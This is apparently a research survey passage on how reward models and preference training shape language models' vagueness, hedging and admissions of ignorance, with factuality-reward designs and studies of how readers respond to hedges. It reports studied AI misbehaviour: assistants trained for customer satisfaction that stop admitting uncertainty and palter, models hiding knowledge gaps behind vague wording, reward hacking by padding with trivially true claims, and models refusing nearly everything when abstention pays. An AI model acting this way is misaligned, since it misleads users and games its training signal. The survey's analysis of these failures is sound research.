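The researchers had GPT-4o label 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork training data. It labeled 47.6% of the rejected answers as vague, but only 3.9% of the preferred ones. When only one answer in a pair was vague, it was the rejected one 96% of the time. This points against the researchers' suggestion that reward models learn to favor vague statements because these are harder to prove false and so are penalized less in the training data.

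A reward model trained on this data should have learned to penalise vagueness. The results may conflict because the two sets contain different kinds of vague answer. Many of the vague answers in the training data may just be poor, while the test contains fluent overviews that look thorough. The training data also favoured lists. In 17.3% of pairs only the preferred answer had a list, compared with 9.1% where only the rejected answer did. A reward model could have learned from such pairs to value lists and wide coverage, and then applied this to the test. If so, we can infer little from the 61% about a reply such as "a place that shaped her early life", which is neither broad nor a list.

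The researchers also tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, and retrained the reward models on 1,000 of these altered pairs. The share of tests in which the models chose the vague version fell by about 30 points. Their disagreement with the human judges fell by 22.8 points (95% confidence interval roughly 9 to 36). Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

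A fairly small amount of data was enough to change the reward models' preference. But the researchers used the same rewriting instructions for the new training pairs and the test, so the models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's broad overviews rather than vagueness in general.

### Penalties for open hedges

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how five reward models respond to hedges, including the model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The questions came from four collections covering general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. For each question, the paper compared a plain answer ("The answer is...") with the same answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

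A hedge makes a right answer slightly less useful, but it makes a wrong answer less harmful because it warns the reader. Fein and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model able to judge the answers should rank them in this order:

right ≥ right with a hedge ≥ wrong with a hedge ≥ wrong

All five reward models broke this rule for wrong answers, significantly preferring the plain version to the hedged one. Adding a hedge to the right answer also reduced their accuracy in telling right answers from wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. When a hedge causes this kind of error, a model in training would get a higher reward for a confident mistake than for a cautious correct answer.

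The test used one fixed hedge and mostly short answers, so it doesn't show how reward models treat a carefully placed "probably" in a long reply. It also tested reward models, not people, and the penalty doesn't have to come from raters who dislike hedges. *Wrong with Confidence* found that models hedge more often when they are wrong. If the answers in preference data follow the same pattern, a reward model could learn to treat a hedge as a sign of error. That would be reasonable when the reward model can't judge the answer itself, but a language model trained on its scores could raise its reward by dropping the hedge without making the answer more accurate.

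Fein and colleagues found a way to reduce the penalty without retraining. They recorded a reward model's activations for answers with and without the hedge, took the average of each set, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction **p** that represents hedging. For each new answer, they then removed the part of its activations **h** that lies along this direction before the reward model computed its score:

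**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

After this change, the reward models scored hedged answers more favourably and rewarded hedging more appropriately. They scored plain answers higher on questions where they ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and hedged answers higher where they got that ranking wrong. The reward models therefore contained some information about the reliability of their own rankings, which the penalty had obscured. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not fall significantly.

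Removing the penalty would not by itself make a language model's hedges informative. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to pick a phrase for each from a fixed scale, such as the seven steps from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again, but their choices often failed to follow the order of the numbers, especially when describing how uncertain a prediction was. Giving the models the summary figures, so they didn't have to work them out, did not solve the problem. Most of the models were small, but they included GPT-5.4.

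Reward models may even favour details for their own sake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* cites work by Park and colleagues that reported a "concreteness bias", a preference for answers containing specific-sounding details. This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for vagueness, but reward models could have both preferences if they favour anything that makes an answer look thorough. A long list of topics or a precise-looking figure can have that effect even when the writer doesn't know the subject.

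### What replaced "I don't know" in a shopping assistant

Fein and colleagues measured scores without testing how training on them changes a model. In a shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues compared two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, before and after preference training for immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as assistants and had a table of product features, while customers could see only the prices.

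In each test, a customer asked for a particular feature. The table listed it for the cheapest product as present, absent or not specified. The researchers then had a language model classify what the assistant claimed about that product. These are the results for Llama-3-8B before and after training:

| Feature in the product table | Assistant claimed it was present | Assistant expressed uncertainty | Assistant said it was absent |
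|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

When the table did not specify the feature, Llama-3-8B expressed uncertainty in most cases before training. After training, it did so in fewer than one in ten, and usually gave the customer the answer they wanted. Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way, and its rate of expressing uncertainty fell from 61.7% to 10.9%.

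The models did not seem to have lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues also asked them directly, in multiple-choice form, whether each product had the feature, and used the probability of "yes" as a measure of belief. They then calculated an index of indifference to truth:

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index of 0 means the model's claims match its beliefs perfectly (or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would), and 1 means the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The researchers conclude that the models became less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it, though they caution that these probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

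The table mostly shows false confidence, but the replies also contained more empty rhetoric (up 39.8%) and more weasel words (up 26.8%), according to a language-model judge. The increases were smaller, at 9.4% and 9.9%, in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant.

The figure for weasel words is hard to interpret because the judge's instructions list "might" and "could" as examples, so an honest hedge could count as one. The human raters also agreed least on this category. The judge matched the majority of raters in 83.3% of cases, but since most replies fell into the same class, much of that agreement could be chance.

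In one example from the paper, a customer who needed an OLED television asked which of three sets had that kind of screen. The table gave no screen type for two of them. Before training, Llama-2-7B told the customer that this information was missing. Afterwards, it wrote that the two sets "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which are typical selling points of OLED screens. It did not say that either set had an OLED screen, or that the table lacked this information.

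In another example, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The table's filter entry for the cheapest model was blank. Before training, Llama-3-8B recommended a more expensive model that had the filter. Afterwards, it recommended the cheapest as one that "may meet your requirement" and described its cord and bagless design. The customer cannot tell from the hedge "may" that the filter information was missing from the table.

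Both replies hide missing knowledge. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate types of misleading language, so the examples don't show how common such replies are. The table doesn't either, because the classifier had to label each reply as claiming the feature was present, claiming it was absent, or expressing uncertainty. It could have counted a strong hint as a claim that the feature was present.

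Liang and colleagues also estimated how each type of language affected the customers' choices. Weasel words slightly worsened them before training but had no clear effect afterwards, and empty rhetoric made no meaningful difference at either stage. *Paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements, did the most harm after training, nearly twice as much as before. The vacuum cleaner reply is the paper's example of paltering. Vague phrases therefore did little harm by themselves, but not saying that information was missing could lead a customer to buy the wrong product.

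The two models are small and old by current standards, and the training rewarded customer satisfaction measured before the customer could discover a mistake. Developers of current assistants may use better checks. The experiment shows only that preference training can remove admissions of ignorance.

### Evasive answers on sensitive subjects

Training a model to be harmless could create a separate incentive to evade questions. If raters mark down every reply that might cause harm, a model can avoid low scores by refusing or by saying nothing definite, even when it knows the answer. Such evasion would not count as masking, because it would not hide missing knowledge.

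Whether raters reward refusals depends on the data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found no clear difference in refusals between preferred and rejected answers in the preference data it analysed. More toxic answers were more likely to be rejected, and preferred answers had a slightly more positive tone. These raters seem to have mildly preferred pleasant replies, but not refusals.

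Noncommittal language is common on political topics. When Liang and colleagues tested five models from 2024, the judge found weasel words in 36% to 83% of replies to questions about political opinions. It also found them in 91% of GPT-4o-mini's replies to bad-faith questions about conspiracy theories. The study doesn't compare these models with versions that had no harmlessness training, so it can't show what caused this language. A phrase such as "some people believe" may also be the most accurate way to describe a disagreement.

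### Problems that models detect but don't mention

*Knowing but Not Showing* offers a similar explanation for why models rarely point out that a question is ambiguous. The study tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 55% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the question, they nearly always answered it. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

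The contrast is real but probably smaller than it looks, because most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. A model that labels nearly everything ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous questions without identifying what makes them ambiguous. GPT-4 tended to label questions as clear, and it recognised only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

The researchers suggest that training rewards answers people find helpful, so models learn not to mention ambiguities they detect. They did not test this, which would require comparing the same model before and after preference training, as Liang and colleagues did with the shopping assistants. Base models might also answer ambiguous questions directly, because most questions in their training text are followed by answers.

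### How both findings could be true

Reward models could penalize hedges without penalizing vagueness. A hedge makes a weakness in the answer obvious, but a grader who doesn't know the subject may not notice what a vague statement leaves out. Preference training might then teach models to hide missing knowledge behind vague answers instead of admitting it. This is an inference from separate experiments, and no study described here has tested it directly.

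A simple model shows when it would happen. Suppose a language model lacks a fact and can make a specific guess, give a vague answer or admit that it doesn't know. Let *p* be the chance that the guess is right, *d* the chance that the grader notices a wrong guess, and *e* the penalty for a mistake the grader notices. Let *v* be the penalty for vagueness and *a* the penalty for an admission. The expected losses are

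specific guess: (1 − *p*) × *d* × *e*

vague answer: *v*

admission: *a*

Training should favour the reply with the smallest loss. The table uses the invented values *p* = 0.1, *e* = 1 and *v* = 0.2.

| Mistakes the grader notices | Penalty for admission | Loss for a guess | Loss for a vague answer | Loss for an admission | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Specific guess |
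| 50% | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Vague answer |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Admission |

If graders rarely catch mistakes, the model does best by inventing an answer. This matches the shopping experiment, where customers could not check the products' features and the assistants usually claimed that the products had them. If graders catch more mistakes but still dislike admissions of ignorance, the model does best by answering vaguely. Better fact-checking alone could therefore replace invented answers with vague ones, whose faults are harder to see. Admitting ignorance is the model's best option only if graders penalize it less than both vagueness and guessing.

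The weakest assumption is that graders penalize vague answers less than admissions of ignorance. The evidence on hedges comes from five reward models scoring short answers, and the evidence on vagueness comes from four older models scoring long scientific overviews. Nobody compared a vague answer directly with an admission. The count of the Skywork data suggests that ordinary vague answers usually lose, and in *PRISM-X*, participants rated more specific replies higher. If graders dislike vagueness more than "I don't know", a model should learn to guess or to admit ignorance, and masking would need another explanation.

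### An experiment to check it

A first experiment could compare the penalties without training anything. Researchers would choose questions about facts that a reward model's graders could not easily guess, and write five replies to each:

- the right answer
- a specific wrong answer
- a coarse answer with no comment, such as "1958"
- a coarse answer that discloses the gap, such as "1958, but I don't know the exact date"
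- a vague answer

The replies should be equally long and cover the same number of topics, because Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models were sensitive to length, and breadth complicates the results of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Several current reward models would score the replies, as would two groups of people, one that does not know the right answers and one that sees them first. The proposed explanation predicts that the reward models and the uninformed group will score the vague answer above the one that admits a gap in knowledge, and that the informed group will not.

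A second experiment would test whether training has the predicted effect. Researchers would start with a model that often admits ignorance, record which facts it can reliably produce, and train four copies of it. One copy would be trained with an ordinary reward model and another with the same reward model after removing its hedging direction. The other two would repeat this comparison with a fact-checker that catches most specific errors. For the facts that the original model lacked, researchers would count how often each copy admitted not knowing, invented an answer or gave a vague one.

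If the explanation is right, masking should be most common in the copy trained with the fact-checker and the ordinary reward model, and admissions should be more common in the copies trained without the hedging penalty. The explanation would fail if the copies replaced admissions only with invented details, even when the fact-checker caught most of those details. The researchers would also need to check that the copies had not become equally vague about facts the original model knew, since that would suggest the vagueness was a habit.

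## Whether training can reward detail without rewarding invention

Developers who don't trust human raters to notice mistakes can have a program check the model's claims during training and use its score as the reward. What the model learns then depends on what the score counts.

### Why precision alone is not enough

The obvious score to reward is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct. But an answer with one correct claim scores 100%, the same as an answer with fifty claims that are all correct, and is much easier to write. For this reason, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that rewarding precision alone encourages short answers with little detail. It also encourages general answers, because "Bellevue is a hospital" counts as much as the year it was founded.

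Counting the correct claims as well does not solve the problem, because those claims may have little to do with the question. Chen and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a model recites the same accurate Wikipedia article whatever the user asks, and scores highly on both precision and detail. A milder version occurred in their early experiments when the model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that "specific details about his work are not readily available", then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

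Wildes was the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation from the United States in the 1970s, so details of his work are easy to find. The model's reply included a statement that information was missing, but it described this as a gap in the public record when the gap was in the model's own knowledge. The rest of the reply could apply to any immigration lawyer.

### A reward with three parts

Chen and colleagues designed a reward to prevent both problems:

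reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number for which the checker finds support on the web. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail, though each extra supported claim adds less than the one before. B is 1 if the original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judges the answer better than a reference answer it wrote itself, and 0 otherwise.

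The table applies the formula to three hypothetical answers. The short one makes 3 claims, all correct. The long one makes 40, of which 30 are correct. The padded one adds 10 true but general statements to the long one. Only the long answer without padding beats the reference.

| Answer | Precision term only | With detail (λ = 0.01) | With detail (λ = 0.1) | Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
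| Short | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Long | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Padded | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.16 | 0.78 |

The detail term raises the long answer's score above the short one's, but the padded answer still scores highest. Only the relevance bonus puts the unpadded answer first. Because the bonus is fixed, a padded answer with 30 general statements instead of 10 would score 0.85 and rank first again.

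Padding pays because of how the precision term changes when a model adds a claim. If the claim has a chance *p* of being right, the average score rises when

(F + *p*)/(T + 2) > F/(T + 1)

which simplifies to *p* > F/(T + 1). In other words, a claim is worth adding if its chance of being right is higher than the answer's current score. A statement that is certain to be true always passes this test, whatever it is about.

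### What each part of the reward did

Chen and colleagues trained versions of the model with different parts of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions that need long factual answers. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
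| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | n/a |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term improved precision and increased the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred these answers even less often. Chen and colleagues found that correct but general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both measures. Training on precision and relevance together raised precision by 23.1 points, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers in 54.4% of comparisons.

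Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) saw similar behaviour in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* when they trained a different model, Qwen3-8B, on a reward based on the same kind of claim-by-claim check. Its score on AlpacaEval, a general test of how helpful answers are, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. They report that models trained this way added correct but irrelevant information and replaced informative details with "high-level, trivially true statements".

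### Why detail rose anyway

The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 even when the reward had no detail term. This complicates the warning that precision rewards shorten answers. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are right, so a model can raise it by removing wrong claims or by adding right ones. More than half of the claims in the original model's answers were wrong, so adding even a claim with a 50% chance of being right would have raised a typical answer's precision. Adding claims stops raising precision only when the new claims are less likely to be right than those already in the answer.

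Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the 1 in the denominator also favours longer answers. An answer with a single claim scores 0.5 if the claim is correct, while an answer with fifty claims, all correct, scores 0.98. The effect is much smaller for long answers. At 70% precision, going from 40 claims to 80 raises the score by less than 0.01.

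Choosing training examples for their precision can still reduce detail. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues had the original model write ten answers to each question and trained it on the most precise one. This cut the average number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Later training on precision alone added 12.5 claims, but about half of that gain only made up for the 6 lost in this earlier step.

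The rise in F shows only that the model wrote more true statements, which may not have made its answers more informative. Weighting the claims as Core does would give a better measure of detail.

The gains may also be hard for others to repeat. Amatya and colleagues reran the method with about a tenth of the original training. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9, though such a short run can't show that the full method fails. They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the trained model's biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. But the training may not have caused them, because removing irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's precision by about 7 points and the trained model's by only 4.

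### Letting the user choose the standard

The rewards above set one balance between detail and accuracy for every user. In February 2026, Gong and colleagues proposed *factuality-controlled generation*, in which the user states what share of the claims must be correct. A doctor might ask for 100% and a novelist for 60%.

The training examples came from biographies of 450 people written by the model itself, Mistral-7B. GPT-4 split each biography into claims, and Mistral-7B estimated how likely each claim was to be true. The least likely claims were deleted one at a time until a check against Wikipedia showed that the rest met a target accuracy, and GPT-4 joined the remaining claims into a paragraph. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% gave the model examples of the same biography for different accuracy targets.

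The table shows how often biographies of 183 other people met the target.

| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Instruction without training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Instruction with training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking the untrained model for greater accuracy did not work. Training helped, but more than three quarters of the biographies still missed the target at every level shown. Oddly, a user who needs 80% accuracy would do better to ask for 100%, because a biography with no errors also meets the 80% standard. Asking for 100% produces a biography that meets the 80% standard at least 23.6% of the time, compared with 18.7% when asking for 80%.

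The method deletes doubtful claims instead of making them less specific, so a model that is unsure of a birth date learns to leave it out rather than give only the year. Gong and colleagues tested the method only on English biographies and with one fairly small model. A stronger model might follow the instruction better.

### Charging for unnecessary content

Another way to discourage vague answers is to score them against a *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer should contain. The reward is usually the weighted share of those points that the answer covers, so a vague answer scores badly, but extra text doesn't lower the score. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) is one attempt to use this kind of reward to reduce invention in long answers.

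In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions with an ordinary rubric reward. Coverage of the rubrics rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became almost four times as long. One reply about allergies and coughing signed off with "Stay well!" and then restarted its explanation more than once. The share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, and GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

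Their remedy, FORK, charges for sentences that are unnecessary or wrong:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence.
2. Each rubric point that the answer covers has one credit, which the units that address it share equally. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter.
3. The grader, also a language model, sets a minimum credit for the answer. Units that reach it count as necessary.
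4. The grader judges separately whether each unit is correct.

Precision, P, is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. Recall, R, is the share of the rubric covered. The reward combines them:

reward = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

A higher β gives recall more weight. At β = 1, both padding and extreme brevity lower the score. Suppose a rubric has ten equally important points. An answer that covers six of them, with 80% of its sentences necessary and correct, scores 0.69. A rambling answer that covers seven, with only 25% of its sentences necessary and correct, scores 0.37. A single correct sentence that covers one point scores 0.18.

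With this reward, the medical model covered 32.5% of the rubrics, and 53.2% of its sentences were necessary and correct. It won 68.0% of comparisons with the original. Raising β to 1.25 increased coverage to 35.8%, the same as with the ordinary reward, but lowered the share of necessary and correct sentences to 49.0%. On science questions, the version with β = 1.25 won 61.5% of comparisons, against 38.6% for the ordinary reward.

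Much simpler changes had mixed results. Adding two items for necessary and correct content to each rubric raised the win rate on medical questions only to 4.3%. Having the grader compare whole answers raised it to 65.4%, almost as high as FORK's, but those answers covered only 27.5% of the rubrics.

FORK made the model's medical answers more complete but not more accurate. GPT-5.4 scored them 4.81 out of 7 for factual correctness, compared with 4.90 for the original model, while completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73. FORK thus avoided most of the damage that the ordinary rubric reward did to accuracy.

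### The checker, the judge and the price of an error

All of these methods need a reliable fact-checker. Two members of Amatya's team labeled 300 claims by hand. On the claims where their labels agreed, the checker was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Evidence is probably harder to find for obscure details than for general statements, so a model could learn to leave out details it knows. The choice of evidence also matters, since precision fell by about 20 points when the team checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches.

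Relevance is harder to judge. In the same hand-labelled sample, a language model was right about 99% of the claims it kept as relevant, but only 55% of those it removed. When Ryu and colleagues compared their grader's verdicts with the majority verdict of three leading models, the correlation was 0.70 for factual correctness and 0.53 for necessity. The judge in the three-part reward is instructed not to verify any facts, so an answer full of invented details could win the relevance bonus, and only the precision term would count against it.

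The remaining choice is how heavily to penalize an error. In the three-part reward, the penalty depends on the rest of the answer. If 30 of 40 claims are right, another claim improves the precision term only if its chance of being right is above 73%. If only 10 are right, a 24% chance is enough. The reward therefore penalizes guessing least on the subjects the model knows least about. A detail term encourages guessing further, lowering the 73% threshold to about 65% when λ = 0.1.

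Chen, Asai and colleagues chose a much harsher rule. The reward is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the documents a search has found, and 0 otherwise. This favours short answers, because if each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of earning the reward and one with 50 has an 8% chance. In their test on biographies, the answers got shorter, mostly by losing errors. The number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

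This was possible because the training also penalized the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which included writing fairly full answers. When the researchers weakened this penalty, the model earned the reward by writing brief, uninformative answers.

### Whether any of these rewards an admission

Some rewards for short questions give credit for "I don't know". *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it a tenth of the credit for a right answer. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives it half. The table shows how sure a model must be for an answer to earn more, on average, than "I don't know".

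| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Reliability* | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

Under the last rule, a model trained only to maximize the reward would decline every question it was not certain about. The penalty for changing its behaviour kept it answering many of them. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, it declined 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. But credit for abstention can also lead a model to refuse almost everything, as happened when Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL with the learning rate in its published code.

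None of the three rules distinguishes an honest admission of not knowing from a vague answer in a long text. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that their model openly acknowledged uncertainty about particular facts in long answers, but the reward didn't require it to. The phrase "a place that shaped her early life" contradicts no document, so it would receive the same reward of 1 as "I don't know where she was born".

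The three-part reward gives even less credit for admitting ignorance. A reply that only admits ignorance makes no claims, so its precision and detail terms are both zero, the same as for a reply with ten false claims. In a longer answer, a sentence such as "I don't know who founded it" probably adds nothing to F or T, because the checker extracts only claims it can verify. The answer would then score just as well if it didn't mention the founder at all.

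The examples that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues wrote to start the training even demonstrate silent omission. In one, about the Haymarket riot of 1886, the reasoning leaves open whether two or six people died at an earlier protest and includes a plan to "just mention multiple casualties". The answer then says that police killed "several people". In another, the reasoning names the discoverers of a French cave but marks the names as doubtful, and the answer leaves them out and credits "three local teenagers". Both answers are examples of masking, because a reader who sees only the answer would not know that details were missing.

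The trained model's answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York follows the same pattern. The original model had invented a founder and a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left out both without comment and described the emergency department as one of the busiest in the city. It also added the hospital's correct address, which the original model had omitted, so the answer had not simply become vaguer.

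The other two methods don't encourage models to admit ignorance either. Gong and colleagues created no training example when no set of claims met the target. With 450 people and ten targets, they could have had 4,500 examples, but they had 3,302. In many of the missing cases, the model presumably knew too little, so an example of admitting ignorance would have been most useful there. Under FORK, an admission would rarely match a point on the rubric. When it didn't, it would count as an unnecessary sentence and lower the reward, unless the program that splits the answer discarded it first.

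Training a model to choose its level of detail can make it abstain less often. When Ellinger and Groh compared their trained models with the originals, a language-model judge preferred the original's answer in 1,103 cases. In 916 of these, the original had abstained and the trained model had given a wrong answer.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to rewarding disclosure. It trains a model to give a confidence figure for each claim in a long answer and to match those figures to how often the claims are right. Readers who saw the figures could tell which details are doubtful, but the method also uses the figures to filter out claims, and readers can't see which ones were removed.

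To reward honest admissions of ignorance, a training method would have to account for what the model could have answered. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that identify objects in pictures. These models often gave a general name when they could produce a more specific one. The method has the model answer several times and bases the reward on the best of those answers, so the reward doesn't require more detail than the model can supply.

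Developers could apply the same idea to the question about Mark Bils. If the model's sampled answers agreed on the correct year but none gave his full date of birth, "1958, but I don't know the exact date" would earn full credit, and "1958" alone slightly less. If the samples repeatedly gave the right date, the claim not to know it would be false and would lose credit. An invented date would earn the least in both cases. The main difficulty would be distinguishing a date the model can reliably produce from a lucky guess, which requires many samples for each question.

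## How readers respond to vague and hedged answers

An answer that says police killed "several people" hides a gap in the model's knowledge only if readers don't notice that the number is missing, or don't wonder why. Researchers have studied explicit hedges more often than vague answers that don't signal uncertainty, but a few recent experiments provide some evidence on both.

### Showing, removing or blurring doubtful claims

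*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared five ways of presenting text that contains errors. The participants, 148 IBM employees in 22 countries, imagined they were journalists and read four biographies each. ChatGPT had written the biographies, and human checkers had marked an average of 43% of the claims as wrong.

Each participant saw one of five versions of the text. The first was unchanged, the second highlighted the wrong claims in orange, and the third highlighted the correct ones in blue. The fourth replaced the wrong claims with "[..]". The fifth made the wrong claims vaguer, so that a move to Paris in 1950 became a move "to another country in the 1950s".

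After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was true, using the text or a linked Wikipedia article. They also rated the answer and the system from 1 to 5.

| Version | Trustworthiness of the system | Correctness of the answer | Completeness of the answer | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.45 | 78% |
| Wrong claims highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 3.39 | 66% |
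| Correct claims highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 3.61 | 78% |
| Wrong claims removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.07 | 86% |
| Wrong claims blurred | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.43 | 90% |

Participants rated the versions with the wrong claims removed or blurred as significantly more trustworthy and correct than the other three. They were also significantly better at judging statements with either of these versions than with the wrong claims highlighted. The versions did not differ significantly in completeness, relevance, conciseness or coherence, or in how much participants wanted to use the system.

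Readers were right to rate the blurred text as more correct, because it no longer contained the known errors. Their task was also easier because the false statements came from the original biographies. The study therefore shows that readers trust a text more when its errors are removed, not that they trust it more because it is vague.

In the version with removed claims, the mark "[..]" showed readers that something was missing, yet they trusted the system as much as readers of the blurred text did. Hiding the omission did not increase trust, although groups of about 30 people are too small to rule out a modest difference.

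The blurred passages weren't marked, and Do and Geyer don't report asking participants whether they had noticed anything. Readers of the blurred text rated it about as complete as the unchanged text. They also gave the lowest ratings for how well they understood when the system might be wrong (2.97, compared with 3.26 for the unchanged text). Both results would make sense if readers didn't notice the blurring, but neither difference is statistically significant.

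The blurring combined several kinds of change. A language model did the first rewrite, and the researchers then edited whatever it had not converted properly. The extended version of *Hide or Highlight* lists their editing patterns. Some make a claim less specific, such as changing "in New York" to "in the US". Others replace "retire" with "step away" or add "probably", which openly signals uncertainty. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of removing detail without signalling uncertainty.

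The experiment also relied on human checkers to identify the wrong claims. An automatic system would miss some, as selective abstraction missed the false date of George Cukor's death. If making the other wrong claims vaguer led readers to trust the text more, they would probably believe the remaining errors more readily.

Developers can also raise readers' trust by marking doubtful content openly instead of hiding it. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, ran two experiments with a total of 208 participants, who preferred and trusted answers in which colours showed how factual every phrase was, and found them easier to check than plain text.

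### What an open hedge does

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. For two groups, a random half of its answers began with a hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether the answer was right. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

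First-person hedges lowered the share of participants' answers that agreed with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8%, and raised the share that were correct from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without access to the AI were correct most often, at 74.2%. First-person hedges also made participants less willing to use the system, but hardly changed how trustworthy they thought it was.

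Hedges prompted some people to check the answer. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of the questions with a hedged answer, compared with 23.0% of the other questions. Clicks on the links in the AI's answers did not clearly increase.

The wording also affected what readers thought the problem was. Among those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% attributed them to the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. Readers who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. An answer that presents a gap in the model's knowledge as a gap in the public record, as one did for the lawyer Leon Wildes, could therefore mislead readers even though it acknowledges that information is missing.

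Random hedges can help only if the system is wrong often enough. When the AI was wrong, an impersonal hedge raised the share of correct final answers by 15.2 percentage points, from 32.8% to 48.0%. When the AI was right, the hedge lowered that share by 11.7 points, from 94.8% to 83.1%. If *r* is the share of questions the AI gets right, the average effect in points is

15.2(1 − *r*) − 11.7*r*

This is positive only if *r* is below about 57%. The same calculation for first-person hedges, which gained 8.4 points and lost 3.0, gives a limit of about 74%. These limits are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis and people might treat a more accurate system differently. But they suggest that if a system is usually right, its hedges must fall mainly on its wrong answers if they are to help.

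The strength of the hedge also matters. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". So a strong hedge can lead nearly everyone to ignore a correct answer. But medium levels of uncertainty may increase trust, according to a finding by Xu and colleagues cited in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025).

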